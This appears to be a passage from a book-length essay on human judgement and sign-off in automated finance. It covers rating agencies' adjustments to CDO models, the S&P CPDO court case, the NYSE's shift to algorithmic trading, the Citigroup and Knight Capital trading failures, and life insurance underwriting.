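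That claim was easy to believe for an ordinary company's bonds. The analyst has to judge the company's management and its industry's prospects, and usually no single calculation settles the grade. The company also can't easily change itself to earn a better one. In structured finance, a bank makes new securities out of a pool of existing debts, and a simulation shows what share of the securities qualifies for each grade. The agencies gave banks their software for free, so a bank could test a design and change it before asking for a rating. Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the rated value of the structured deals they studied was AAA, compared with 12% for corporate bonds.

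### How a simulation sets the size of the AAA tranche

Those deals were collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a company that buys a pool of debts, such as business loans or mortgage securities, with money it raises by selling bonds of its own. It sells these bonds in layers, called tranches. The holders of the top tranche get their money first, and the holders of the bottom tranche take the first losses.

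The commission's staff explain the effect with a CDO that owns two $1 bonds, each with a 50% chance of paying nothing. It sells a senior bond and a junior bond, also for $1 each. If the two defaults are independent, the senior bond fails only when both happen, which is 25% of the time, while the junior bond fails 75% of the time. If the two bonds always default together, the senior and junior bonds each fail half the time, so the layers give the senior bond no extra protection.

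A rating agency's software did the same thing on a larger scale:

1. An analyst entered the default risk of each debt in the pool, the amount that lenders would recover after a default, and the correlation between defaults.
2. The software simulated the pool's future thousands of times and ranked the results by the size of the loss.
3. It found the loss that the pool exceeded in only a tiny share of the runs, a share fixed by the agency's standard for AAA.
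4. The tranches below the AAA tranche had to be large enough to absorb that loss. The rest of the deal could be AAA, provided that a separate test of the deal's cash flows showed that the tranche would survive.

In an invented pool of 100 loans of $1 million, each loan has a 5% chance of default, nothing is recovered after a default, and the AAA tranche may fail in at most 0.21% of cases. If defaults are independent, more than 12 loans default about 0.15% of the time, so a cushion of $12 million is enough and $88 million can be rated AAA. If instead the chance of default is 3% in a normal economy and 23% in a bad one, and there is a 10% chance of a bad economy, the average is still 5%, but the loans tend to default together. The cushion then has to grow to $32 million, and the AAA tranche shrinks to $68 million.

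Changing the correlation assumption changes the amount of AAA bonds in this example by $20 million, even though the average loan is no better or worse. A lender's records also help least with this input, because they may cover few bad economies or none.

### What the agency added to its model's results

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's model inputs and results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. A later paper identifies the agency as S&P. Griffin and Tang first checked whether the model was unusual by feeding the agency's average inputs into a standard textbook simulation. The AAA shares from the simulation and the agency's model had a correlation of 0.82, so the model was fairly conventional.

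On average, 63.4% of a deal could be rated AAA under the agency's model, but 75.5% actually was. Griffin and Tang call the difference of 12.1 percentage points the "adjustment", and it was upward in 84% of the deals. They write in their abstract that the AAA tranches were "12.1% larger", but that figure is a share of the whole deal. The AAA tranches were about 19% larger than the model supported.

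The agency made its largest adjustments to the deals with the worst model results. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, bringing it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the AAA share was 85.3% and the average adjustment was about zero. The adjustments thus made the AAA shares of very different pools more similar.

The agencies had said that their committees also considered factors outside the model, such as the record of the CDO's manager, insurance, and arrangements for short-term cash. Griffin and Tang tested whether these factors explained the adjustments. The model's AAA share accounted for about half of the variation in the adjustments, while the manager's experience, insurance and cash arrangements together explained less than one additional percentage point. The adjustments did not reflect good results in the cash-flow test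 either. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that some factor missing from their data could still explain them.

The later downgrades are harder to reconcile with good judgement, because the deals with larger adjustments did worse. If the committee had spotted real strengths that the model missed, those deals should have held up better. By Griffin and Tang's estimate with the fullest set of controls, an adjustment ten points larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about a fifth. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports the same two patterns, although its abstract gives no average adjustment.

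People had also loosened one of the model's settings. Until about April 2007, 91% of the AAA tranches met the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down, but not the one for AAA. New deals then began to meet the published AAA standard, while the agency kept monitoring older deals by the looser one. The recorded loss thresholds of 27 CDOs matched one another at all 19 grades, which is nearly impossible for pools so different. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

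Lenders would call these adjustments low-side overrides, and they were far more common than the 5% or 10% that worried bankers. The published rating often differed a great deal from the model's result, so on this evidence the committee's sign-off was not a formality. But the data contain no record of the committee's discussions, so they can't show whether its members formed their own view or gave the bank what it wanted.

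### Pressure from banks and rival agencies

A bank arranging a CDO wanted a large AAA tranche because AAA bonds paid the least interest and the lower tranches were hard to sell. In Griffin and Tang's sample, BBB tranches paid about 2.6 percentage points more than AAA tranches. A bank that disliked the rating it was going to get could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, who told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

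The paper compares two explanations for generous ratings. Under "shopping", each agency rates honestly and the issuer keeps the highest ratings. Under "catering", an agency loosens its standards to win business. The researchers had both S&P's and Moody's inputs for 716 CDOs. The agencies' default correlations differed by 57% on average, and their default probabilities by 30%, but they usually rated the same tranches AAA.

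The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two agencies' AAA tranches. When Moody's model supported an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P raised its own by about 7%. When S&P's model supported the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's raised its own by about 3.5%. The agencies didn't discuss ratings with each other, but a banker could selectively tell one agency about the other's preliminary view. Each agency later made heavier downgrades to the deals that it had originally judged riskier than its rival had.

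Catering explains this better than shopping alone, though the evidence on shopping is mixed. Across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what shopping alone would produce. But Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as would be expected from shopping, although their data end in 2008, before many of the downgrades. The two practices also go together, because an agency has a reason to cater only if its clients can shop.

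A comparison within one agency supports the same conclusion. The analysts who rated new CDOs dealt with the banks, while a separate surveillance group used the same model to monitor the deals afterwards. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the two groups' assumptions for 355 deals, using surveillance reports from within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance group assumed default correlations that were about 15% higher on average. It put the quality of the pool at least one notch lower in 37% of deals and at least one notch higher in 10%. Changes in the pools, the time between reports and the mortgage slump of 2007 didn't explain the difference.

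The surveillance group's assumptions were also more accurate, since deals whose correlation it had raised more later suffered worse downgrades. By its figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that would have failed the agency's test. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored these signals. That is plausible, but they showed only that the agency hadn't downgraded the tranches by the time the first surveillance report appeared. The stronger finding is that two groups using the same software reached different results, and the group that dealt with clients was more optimistic.

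### Were the models to blame as well?

Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on "overreliance on statistical models" that failed to allow for defaults rising together across the economy. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, but their account of what the CDOs held makes the claim credible. In CDOs that held asset-backed securities, an average of 70% of the holdings were residential mortgage securities and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three quarters of the pools consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006. *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, which covers CDOs of business loans, found that 63% of them used one of four standard structures. A mistake in a shared model could therefore recur in hundreds of deals.

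The commission's staff describe a Moody's model, introduced in 2003 for mortgages to borrowers with better credit, that simulated each loan in 1,250 economic scenarios. House prices in those scenarios rose about 4% a year on average. Moody's said at the time that it was delegating "the bulk of the determination" of the required cushions to the model. By early 2009, American house prices had fallen 31% from their peak.

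Putting rated mortgage securities into CDOs made the rating errors worse. By mid-2009, just under 10% of the Aaa mortgage securities that Moody's rated in 2006 had failed to repay principal as promised. For Aaa tranches of that year's CDOs, which held large amounts of mortgage securities, the proportion eventually reached about 80%. The CDO model used the mortgage securities' ratings as inputs, so any errors in those ratings were added to the model's own error about how closely defaults would be linked.

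This account seems to conflict with Griffin and Tang's, in which the agency would have done better to follow its model. But they measured departures from the model and didn't test whether the model was right, so their figures are consistent with both accounts.

| What the CDO held | Average adjustment (percentage points) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 | 78.6% |
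| Corporate bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Business loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |

Mortgage CDOs fared worst in the collapse, although they had the smallest average adjustment. If discretion had been the main cause, loan CDOs should have fared worst. The comparison slightly exaggerates how much worse mortgage CDOs did, because large-scale downgrades of loan CDOs had begun only that April and some of the bond CDOs had already matured. But the gap is too wide for the adjustments to explain. The shared error about housing probably caused most of the damage to mortgage CDOs as a class, and discretion made some deals worse than others of the same type.

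Both explanations can therefore be true. The agencies relied on a poor model, and when they overrode it, they mostly made the ratings worse. A committee that distrusted the model's housing assumptions had the authority to demand larger cushions, but the typical adjustment made them smaller, which served the issuer.

### How one AAA rating came about

An Australian court case shows a rating committee at work in much more detail. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO. Its investors in effect sold insurance against defaults by companies in two market indices, worth up to 15 times the money they had put in. When the CPDO lost money, it could increase its bets up to that limit. ABN Amro compared this to the casino strategy of doubling one's stake after a loss.

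Jagot (2012), the judge's official summary of *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, reconstructs how S&P came to rate a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) AAA. To get that rating, the CPDO had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of simulated runs. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would run the simulation, so it worked out inputs that would pass and pressed S&P to adopt them.

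One input was volatility, meaning how sharply the price of default insurance moves. S&P started from 35%, the figure it had used for a similar product, but with that figure and the bank's other inputs, the CPDO couldn't get AAA. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing five times that the historical average was 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P's analysts believed the bank and didn't calculate the figure themselves, though they easily could have.

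Another input was the long-run average price of the insurance. ABN Amro wanted 100 basis points (1% a year), about double the historical average. The higher figure improved the CPDO's results in the simulation. The committee refused and assumed 40 basis points for the first year and 80 for the other nine. It combined these with low volatility because it thought this matched actual market conditions. The CPDO passed, but it would have failed if the committee had extended the 40 basis points to a second year. Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two. She also found that without the false volatility figure, S&P could not reasonably have rated the CPDO AAA.

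At least at first, the committee used its own judgment and rejected the one assumption that looked wrong. But the bank it was dealing with knew which results would pass, and the committee did not check the most important figure.

S&P gave later CPDOs less scrutiny. In September 2006 it rated a second CPDO using month-old modelling, though the product would have failed at the market prices of the time. By the end of October S&P had decided that 15% volatility was too low and should be 25%. It still rated a third CPDO AAA without running the model, because it treated the product as a copy of the second. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO rating wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

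Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the third CPDO through an adviser, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), and got back less than a tenth of their money. Jagot held that S&P's rating was misleading and negligent, and made S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012), a note by the law firm Jones Day, calls the ruling the first known common-law decision that a rating agency owes potential investors a duty of care. The case shows that a client can largely determine a grade even when the committee is active and the model works, but it concerns one unusual product, so it can't show how often banks supplied the decisive inputs.

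### Investors who bought the letter

The councils had formal authority too, since nobody could make them buy the notes. Jagot found that the AAA rating and LGFS's involvement were both decisive for every council, and rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the appeal court as saying that council officers "could never have asked the right questions". American courts had been less sympathetic to investors. In 1999 a judge ruled that an investor's reliance on a rating was "not reasonable", although regulators relied on the same ratings.

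Many larger investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, also lacked the staff to analyse everything they bought, according to the commission's staff, and they generally could not get data on the individual loans in a mortgage security. Using the ratings was a sensible way to save effort, like the principal's unread approvals in the worked example, until the ratings were no longer reliable.

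Some firms and traders did not rely on ratings alone. The insurer AIG used its own models when it sold protection on CDOs. By late February 2007, an index that tracked the cost of insuring BBB mortgage securities had fallen by about a third, almost eight months before Moody's downgraded such securities in large numbers. Anyone who followed the index could see that some traders were looking beyond the ratings.

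Regulators had meanwhile given investors another reason to use ratings. In 1931 the OCC let banks carry publicly traded bonds at book value only if the bonds were rated BBB or better. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' minimum capital to ratings from agencies it recognised, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Under a 2001 rule, an American bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB mortgage security as for an AAA or AA one. Other rules used ratings to limit what money market funds, pension funds and savings associations could buy.

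These rules explain why investors wanted high grades, but not why they wanted AAA specifically. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that AA bonds had nearly the same default record as AAA bonds and would often have satisfied the same rules, yet CDOs issued few of them. They suggest that many investors considered AAA riskless and everything else risky.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, required federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. A national bank must now determine for itself that a bond's issuer can meet its commitments, although it may still consider a rating. The Act made investors responsible again for judging credit, but it couldn't give them the staff or data they needed to do so.

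This part of the Act also left much of the reliance on ratings in place. It doesn't bind state insurance regulators, who still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements, and the international Basel standards still let many countries use them for banks. It also doesn't cover private contracts or investment policies. In a 2004 survey that the commission's staff cite, 87% of the responding organisations with outstanding debt had at some time been required to maintain a particular rating. When S&P cut the CPDO to BBB+ in February 2008, LGFS's own investment policy no longer allowed it to keep the notes on its balance sheet, and it sold them to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million.

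## What was left for traders once algorithms placed the orders?

Share traders have far less time to decide than a rating committee, which could meet, argue and vote before a bond went on sale. Settling a price by hand on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could take up to 30 seconds, but from 2007 an American regulation required the exchange to respond to every incoming order within one second.

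In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) describe how people worked at the exchange before and after the change. When they first visited, in 2003, the exchange assigned each company's shares to a single dealer, called the specialist. Brokers walked up to his post with their clients' orders. He gathered the orders, looked for the price at which supply and demand balanced, and dictated it to a clerk, who typed it into a computer. In this procedure, known as a call auction, everyone trades at the same price. The specialist also traded with his firm's money to stop the price from jumping, and he could see the orders still waiting. When a broker arrived with a large buy order, the specialist remarked that things looked "a little heavy", hinting that many others were buying and that the broker might do better later.

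The specialist had both formal and real authority over the price, within the limits of supply and demand, and he could abuse it. In 2003 the SEC accused several specialist firms of trading ahead of their clients' orders, among other things. The firms settled for $240 million, although a judge later reversed the convictions of leading specialists.

### What the exchange left to people

The exchange's first automated system, Hybrid, had specialists running auctions while software matched orders around them. It worked badly, because by the time a specialist had found a match, somebody else had often taken the other side. "The order walks away from you," one specialist told Beunza and Millo. Specialists still had the right to hold auctions, but few orders were left for them to auction. Specialists and floor brokers took part in almost 20% of trading in 2006 and about half that in 2007.

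Under a second design, introduced in November 2008, software matched orders during normal trading, while people ran the auctions at the opening and the close, in special situations and in crises. The exchange renamed the specialists designated market makers and gave them algorithms that bought and sold on their behalf. In return, they gave up their advance look at other people's orders. They kept a reduced duty to keep quoting prices, a duty that market makers on other exchanges didn't have.

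In 2009 Beunza and Millo watched one of these market makers work in front of six screens. No broker came by for an hour. He explained that he used to read the run of buy and sell orders until he felt in his belly that it was time to trade. Now his algorithm followed a rule he had chosen and placed a buy order whenever the price moved more than three dollars from its average.

If the price of a share moved beyond a fixed threshold, the exchange stopped automatic trading in it and handed control back to the market maker, who held an auction by hand. He didn't choose when to step in, because the exchange had already set the threshold.

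The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 tested this arrangement severely. American share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, and shares in some large companies traded at a cent while others traded at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices. According to the NYSE's own lawyer, the other exchanges cancelled about 15,000 trades and the NYSE floor none. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the floor. A trader who had stood at the Procter & Gamble post recalled that the market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real".

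Beunza and Millo credit the people on the floor, who could tell that no economic news explained the fall. They note that the NYSE's all-electronic sister exchange, Arca, had to cancel trades like the others, so the company's name and location can't explain the difference. But Arca also lacked the NYSE's pause in automatic trading, which might have prevented the absurd prices even if the person who took over had done nothing clever. Much of the evidence about what the floor traders were thinking also comes from the traders and from exchange officials, who had a business to defend. Beunza and Millo doubted that the arrangement would last, since a few minutes of manual trading a day may maintain an experienced trader's skills but not be enough to train a successor.

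### The closed floor

The pandemic provided a better test when the NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020, after two people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19. Trading continued electronically, and the floor partly reopened on 26 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) notes that the designated market makers kept working remotely, while the floor brokers could not trade. The closure therefore tested the value of the brokers and of meeting in person, but it tested the market makers' judgement only indirectly.

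In *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (2025), Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared NYSE shares with similar shares elsewhere, before and after the trading floor closed. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and prices strayed further from their proper level. These pricing errors grew by 2 to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Roesch suggests there that the floor helps because people on it pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and because clients can give a broker some freedom in how to handle an order.

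Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction improved during the same closure. This auction sets the day's final price and accounts for more than 10% of trading. Ordinary investors had to submit their orders for it by 3:50pm, but floor brokers could add or change a special type called the D-Order until ten seconds before the 4pm close. The exchange also published running forecasts of the auction's result, which left out D-Orders until 3:55pm. While the floor was closed, nobody could use D-Orders. During that period, the volume already matched at 3:55pm rose from 56% to 84% of the final volume, and the forecast price came closer to the final one. There was no such change at Nasdaq, which has no floor, and the NYSE's gains disappeared when its floor reopened.

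Part of this improvement follows from the rules. If nearly everyone has to submit by 3:50pm, a forecast made at 3:55pm will be more accurate. Investors who relied on the forecasts still benefited, but the gain came from removing a privilege and is weak evidence about whether brokers have good judgement.

The two studies mostly measure different things, and a floor could help trading during the day but harm it at the close. Hu and Murphy suggest this in a footnote, where they describe the brokers' late access as a possible subsidy to firms that must also quote prices all day. Some conflict remains, because Roesch says that the quality of the auctions got worse too. The daytime finding is the better evidence that people mattered, since Brogaard and colleagues also used two partial reopenings to trace the effect to in-person contact. The effect was modest, though, and it concerns brokers who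 carry out orders more than anyone who sets a price.

Two technical failures that halted trading on different exchanges in the same week of July 2015 are more informative about the market makers. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) found that when one halt removed market makers who had no duty to trade, the ease of trading elsewhere didn't change. It concluded that designated market makers, who have a duty to keep quoting, do make a difference. That difference could come from the duty, which a firm can meet with an algorithm, and not from the person on the floor.

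Software has taken over more of the brokers' work. Since 29 August 2025, floor brokers have used only outside software that automates the entry of D-Orders (Lichoulas, 2025, *NYSE Closing Auction*).

### The automated desk

Most trading firms have no trading floor to fall back on. In late 2011, Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra interviewed 14 senior people in the business for a British government study, *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (2012). One called his staff "anti-traders". His systems chose and placed the trades, and the staff's job was to wind down the firm's positions when the market behaved strangely or a system failed. Another said his traders spent their time adjusting how much weight an algorithm gave each input.

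The interviewees described fairly clear grounds for stepping in. If market data arrived late, the models were working from outdated prices and somebody had to shut them down. Sudden price moves were another danger, because a model fitted to normal days doesn't account for events such as a minister resigning or a company failing. At one firm, the decision to stop was partly automatic. After a move of 2 or 3%, the software treated its forecasts as unreliable and sold what it held.

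A person who decides how an algorithm should trade can still do a lot of damage. The official account of the Flash Crash, which Beunza and Millo summarise, starts with a trader at a Kansas fund who gave an algorithm 75,000 futures contracts to sell. The algorithm sold faster when trading volume rose, on the theory that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But much of that day's volume came from high-frequency firms trading rapidly in the same contracts. The algorithm sped up, prices fell, and those firms withdrew. A person had chosen the amount and the rule, and the harm came because the rule didn't suit that day's market.

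Someone watching the algorithms trade often couldn't have understood what was happening. Firms divide up knowledge of their models to stop employees from taking it to a competitor. At one firm in the British interviews, each researcher knew the parts he had written, and only one or two people could see the whole. Smaller firms use algorithms that larger ones built. One interviewee recalled asking a fund's head of trading how far her actual trading costs departed from her estimates. She said zero, and then asked whether one hundredth of a percent sounded reasonable. The story is secondhand and perhaps unkind, but *On studying algorithms ethnographically* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2018) likewise describes trading algorithms as "objects of ignorance" for practitioners as well as the researchers who study them.

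Traders also have little time to intervene. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews and on fieldwork at a trading firm. It describes automated markets as tightly coupled, meaning that one system's output goes straight into the next with hardly any slack for a person to act. The paper recommends that firms look hard for small failures before they grow, but adds that a firm's caution can make the market less stable. The Flash Crash shows how this could happen. A firm that stops trading protects itself, but when many stop together, the remaining sellers can't find buyers.

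### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Trading firms still have a step where a person must approve an order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to Citigroup's London trading firm reconstructs, almost minute by minute, a failure of this step on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order.

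Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels an order that exceeds the limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block produces a warning, and the trader may carry on. Events ran as follows:

1. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket of shares came to $444 billion.
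2. The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.
3. At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The soft block on the basket's total value had worked, but its message gave no figure, for lack of market data. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list.
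4. The hard blocks cancelled every order for a single company's shares that was above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final box then gave the total value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".
5. The trading system refused a few more orders because of missing data and closed markets. It passed the rest to an algorithm that cuts large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day.

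| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| The trader approved in the final box | 291 | $196bn |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during the selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

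A person made the original mistake, and the trader's approval, which should have caught it, stopped nothing. Hard blocks and the trading system's own checks kept $255 billion from reaching the algorithm. The approval failed partly because of the design of the pop-up, which ran to 711 lines, more than anyone can be expected to read while a market is moving. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the bank's soundness, reports that 65 hard blocks were mixed in with the soft ones and criticises a box that traders could easily "click through".

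The trader's approval of the order at the final box is harder to excuse. The box needed no scrolling, its total was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, and the trader still had the right to cancel. The soft-limit warnings were an earlier clue, because a correct order for $58 million, spread over hundreds of companies, would not have set off either the $100 million limit for a basket or the $50 million limit for one company's shares. The field with the missing price had given false reassurance a minute or two earlier, which probably made the order easier to approve.

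Two other teams were supposed to notice. The desk that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to colleagues who usually watched clients' orders. Those colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none. As the market fell, they phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped, and followed up four hours later.

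The trader found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting it to show that the desk had a bet of about $1.1 billion on a rise in shares. It showed a bet of $800 million on a fall, and the figure was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. The trader had clicked past the warnings, but recognised the problem quickly once a single number contradicted a clear expectation.

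### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

No person approved the orders that ruined Knight Capital, a US firm that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's loss to a software update. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and no rule required a colleague to check. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg since.

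On 1 August the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out buy and sell orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01am, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them. It also raised no alarm, and its figures were late when trading was heavy. Because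 the screen wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders, staff had to find the cause themselves.

The technology team had control over the machines, but tried to repair the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards.

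An SEC rule requires one high-level sign-off. The chief executive of a firm with direct access to the exchanges must certify each year that its risk controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, but the document stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply, which isn't what the rule requires. The SEC found that this was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed, and that he believed he was certifying full compliance. Before signing, he had received a report, with supporting certifications from eight senior employees, that contained a similar mistake.

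The oversight suggests that nobody compared the text closely with the rule, but better wording wouldn't have saved the firm. The more serious weakness was in Knight's compliance review, which had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. The summary the chief executive approved was honest, but he could have read every word of it without learning about the danger.

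### Strategies, limits and the off switch

Traders and their managers still decide what to trade, which algorithm to use and what limits it runs within. They can also shut it down. At Citigroup and Knight, shutting down was the weakest of these powers, because people first had to work out that their own firm was causing the problem. Limits work even when nobody has noticed a problem, and the people who set them have time to think. As with the cutoff in credit scoring, whoever sets the limit can have more influence over the outcome than the trader.

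Both firms used that time poorly. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The limit was $4 billion in 2022, so the block would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order, but the firm had never installed it in London. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in the turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been raising concerns about the firm's controls since 2018. That same year, a monitoring desk overlooked a rejected order in a system that didn't rank alerts by size, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

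Knight had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send unintended orders.

Within two weeks of its accident, Citigroup installed the $4 billion block in London, cut the hard limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, and lowered the 15% threshold back to 5%.

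## How much of the price did insurance underwriters still set?

Insurance underwriters had far more time than traders. Americans who applied for life insurance in 2001 waited an average of 42 days for the last of the paperwork, according to industry figures in *Automated Underwriting* (Snell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2003), the record of a 2002 panel discussion. But other people had set much of the price before an underwriter opened the file. In life insurance, this practice began long before computers.

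### Debits and credits

In 1919 Oscar Rogers and Arthur Hunter, a doctor and an actuary at New York Life, published a numerical method for rating applicants. A person with standard mortality counts as 100. The underwriter adds points (debits) for anything that tends to shorten life and subtracts points (credits) for anything that tends to lengthen it. The total is the applicant's expected mortality as a percentage of the standard.

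A hypothetical applicant of 45 starts at the standard score of 100. His weight adds 50 points and his blood pressure 40, and 15 come off because both his parents lived to a great age, which brings his total to 175. If two in every 1,000 standard applicants of his age die within a year, the insurer expects 3.5 deaths per 1,000 people like him. Its expected claims for a year's cover of $100,000 are then $350 instead of $200. Insurers usually price such risks in steps of 25 points, known as tables, so he would be three tables above standard.

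Kita (2006), in *The Rating of Substandard Lives*, quotes Rogers and Hunter's view that an expert who has no data on a hazard is unable to "express an expert judgment" about it. Under their system, whoever compiled the manual of debits had more influence on the price than the underwriter who looked them up. The underwriter still chose which medical records to order and which entries applied.

She also had to decide what to do when conditions made each other worse, because simply adding them up misses the interaction. At the 2002 panel, an actuary in the audience objected that two answers might each be harmless alone but serious together. David Snell replied that he had designed his company's software like an adventure game, in which a player who enters the diabetes room carrying high blood pressure takes more damage. Such software can handle only the combinations its designers thought of.

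### A computer that copied the underwriters

Brown and Brown (1983), in *Toward Computerized Underwriting*, tried to reproduce the decisions of the underwriters at Mutual Life of Canada. The company issued about 80,000 individual policies a year, three quarters of them without a medical examination. Each of these simpler applications took about five days and cost close to $100 to process, although underwriters refused or charged extra in only 3.5% of cases.

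The Browns fitted a statistical model to 824 applications. It used the applicant's age, the answers to two questions on the form, and the number of questions answered "no". They then tried it on the next 829 applications.

| | Underwriters accepted at the standard price | Underwriters refused or charged extra |
|---|---|---|
| Model: accept | 680 | 0 |
| Model: send to an underwriter | 139 | 10 |

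The model agreed with the underwriters in 690 cases, or 83%, but overall agreement is a poor measure here because a rule that accepted everybody would have agreed in 99%. It matters more that the model missed none of the ten difficult cases the underwriters had caught. The company could therefore have issued 680 policies without an underwriter reading the applications, and still caught all ten. But ten cases are very few. A model that misses a quarter of such cases in the long run would still catch ten in a row about once in 18 attempts, and this one had missed two of the 27 in the first batch.

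The Browns also had no data on when applicants died, so they could compare the model only with the underwriters' decisions. In a second version, smoking and drinking improved an applicant's chance of getting the standard price, because the applicants whom the underwriters had accepted smoked and drank more than the others. Like Countrywide's first mortgage system, the model copied experts' decisions without any test of whether they were right.

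Mutual Life had not adopted the model when the paper appeared, because its computer staff were busy with other work. In the published discussion, the actuary John West Hadley hoped that computers would reduce the "rubber stamping" in an underwriter's job. The Browns replied that about 10% of the applications contained no "yes" answers and obviously needed no human underwriter, which suggests that some approvals were already a formality before the software arrived.

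### The cases that still went to a person

In 2001, underwriters still reviewed 86% of American life insurance applications, according to figures that Snell and colleagues discussed, even though 78% of applicants qualified for standard rates or better. On average, insurers had a person review policies as small as $16,000.

Alan Hobbs, one of the panellists, described an application that the software couldn't handle. The applicant said he had been to Mexico 500 times in the past 30 months. The rules on foreign travel didn't cover this, so a person had to read his explanation, which was that he lived in the United States and walked across the border to work. Human review was also a deliberate choice for large policies. Tom Riehm, whose team handled policies averaging about half a million dollars, didn't want to let them through without someone reviewing and signing off on them.

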